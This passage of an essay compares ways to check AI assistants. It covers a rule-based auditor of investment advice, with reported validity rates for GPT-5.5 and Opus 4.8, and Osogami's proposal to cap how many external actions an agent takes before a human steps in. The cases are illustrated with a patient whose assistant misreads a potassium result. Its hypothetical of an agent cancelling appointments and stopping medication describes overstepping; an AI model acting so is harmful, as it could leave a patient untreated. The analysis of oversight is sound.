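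The rest of the scheme suits a private conversation poorly. It requires an independently validated recommendation to compare with the assistant's, and someone to set the weights. A clinic could use its own protocol for this, but Daniel at home has neither. Averaging also fails when the options are distinct. Suppose the assistant recommends repeating the test within 2 hours, the clinic's protocol allows 72, and each has a weight of one half. The average is 37 hours, which falls at 7 a.m. on Sunday, when the clinic is shut. A clinic would do better to phone the patient when the two recommendations differ that much.

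Dixon's simulations also support keeping the fallback simple. When the AI was persistently poor, a plain rule that moved quickly towards the validated recommendation beat the adaptive policy, which did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. A clinic that has just bought an assistant may not know which of these describes it. If the assistant misreads the report, its evidence, recommendation and confidence will all rest on the same wrong number, so separating them will not expose the mistake.

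### Checking a recommendation as an action

Software can also test whether a recommendation is feasible before anyone judges whether it is wise. Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026) do this for investment advice in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*. Their checker turns the advice into orders and applies fixed rules, such as not spending more cash than the client has and not citing facts absent from the file. It also measures whether repeated runs give the same advice and how far that advice agrees with a reference policy.

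In one example, a client has $900 to invest and a broker charges $2.50 for each $1,000, or part of $1,000, in an order. The fee is $2.50 for a single order and $5 for two orders of $450, so the checker rejects the split without needing to know how either investment will perform.

Agreement with the reference was a poor substitute for checking whether recommendations obeyed the rules. Barbieri and colleagues built an artificial adviser to agree with the reference, and it did so closely (0.94 on a scale up to 1), but only 58% of its recommendations obeyed the rules. They also tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 three times on each of 24 difficult scenarios. With a bare prompt, 60% of GPT-5.5's answers and 53% of Opus 4.8's were valid. Stating the rules in words hardly helped, but supplying the fee arithmetic raised these figures to 100% and 99%. The researchers conclude that the models failed mainly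 at computation rather than judgement.

A checker for Daniel's assistant could verify that the quoted potassium matches the latest result in the laboratory's file, that the appointment falls within the time the assistant advised, and that the centre is open and can test blood. It would catch the figure from last year's column, the 5.9 misread as 3.9, and the unsuitable centre. These errors are serious, and fixed rules can find them with little computation and no second model. If the checker runs on every answer, it also works when the assistant gives no advice.

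However, Barbieri and colleagues say that their audit certifies the process, not the result. The checker would pass a number copied correctly from a damaged sample, or a correctly booked visit that Daniel didn't need. It also depends on structured data. If he uploads a blurred photograph instead of a file from the laboratory, the checker has nothing reliable to compare the reading with.

### Regulating by autonomy

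The last proposal limits how much an assistant does by itself, regardless of what it says. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes that developers tell a regulator which actions an agent may take, how many it may take in a row before a human steps in, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe. If experience shows that all sequences of nine actions carry very low risk, the regulator might allow ten. The limit could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and not internal reasoning.

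The booking might take four such actions: searching for centres, checking opening times, choosing a slot and sending Daniel's details. A limit of three would force the assistant to ask him before sending his details, and he might then notice that the centre was wrong. The limit would matter more if the assistant also cancelled his cardiology appointment or asked a pharmacy to stop his spironolactone. Each request might look reasonable alone, but together they could leave his heart failure untreated.

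Osogami designed the proposal to prevent human extinction and irreversible catastrophe, so it would be unfair to reject it for missing a bad blood result. But missing such a result matters to anyone who wants to use autonomy as a general test. Osogami presumes that individual actions, such as generating a document, are acceptable in normal circumstances, but in medicine a single sentence can cause harm. An assistant that tells Daniel his potassium is 3.9 has only answered him, so no limit on the length of its actions would stop it.
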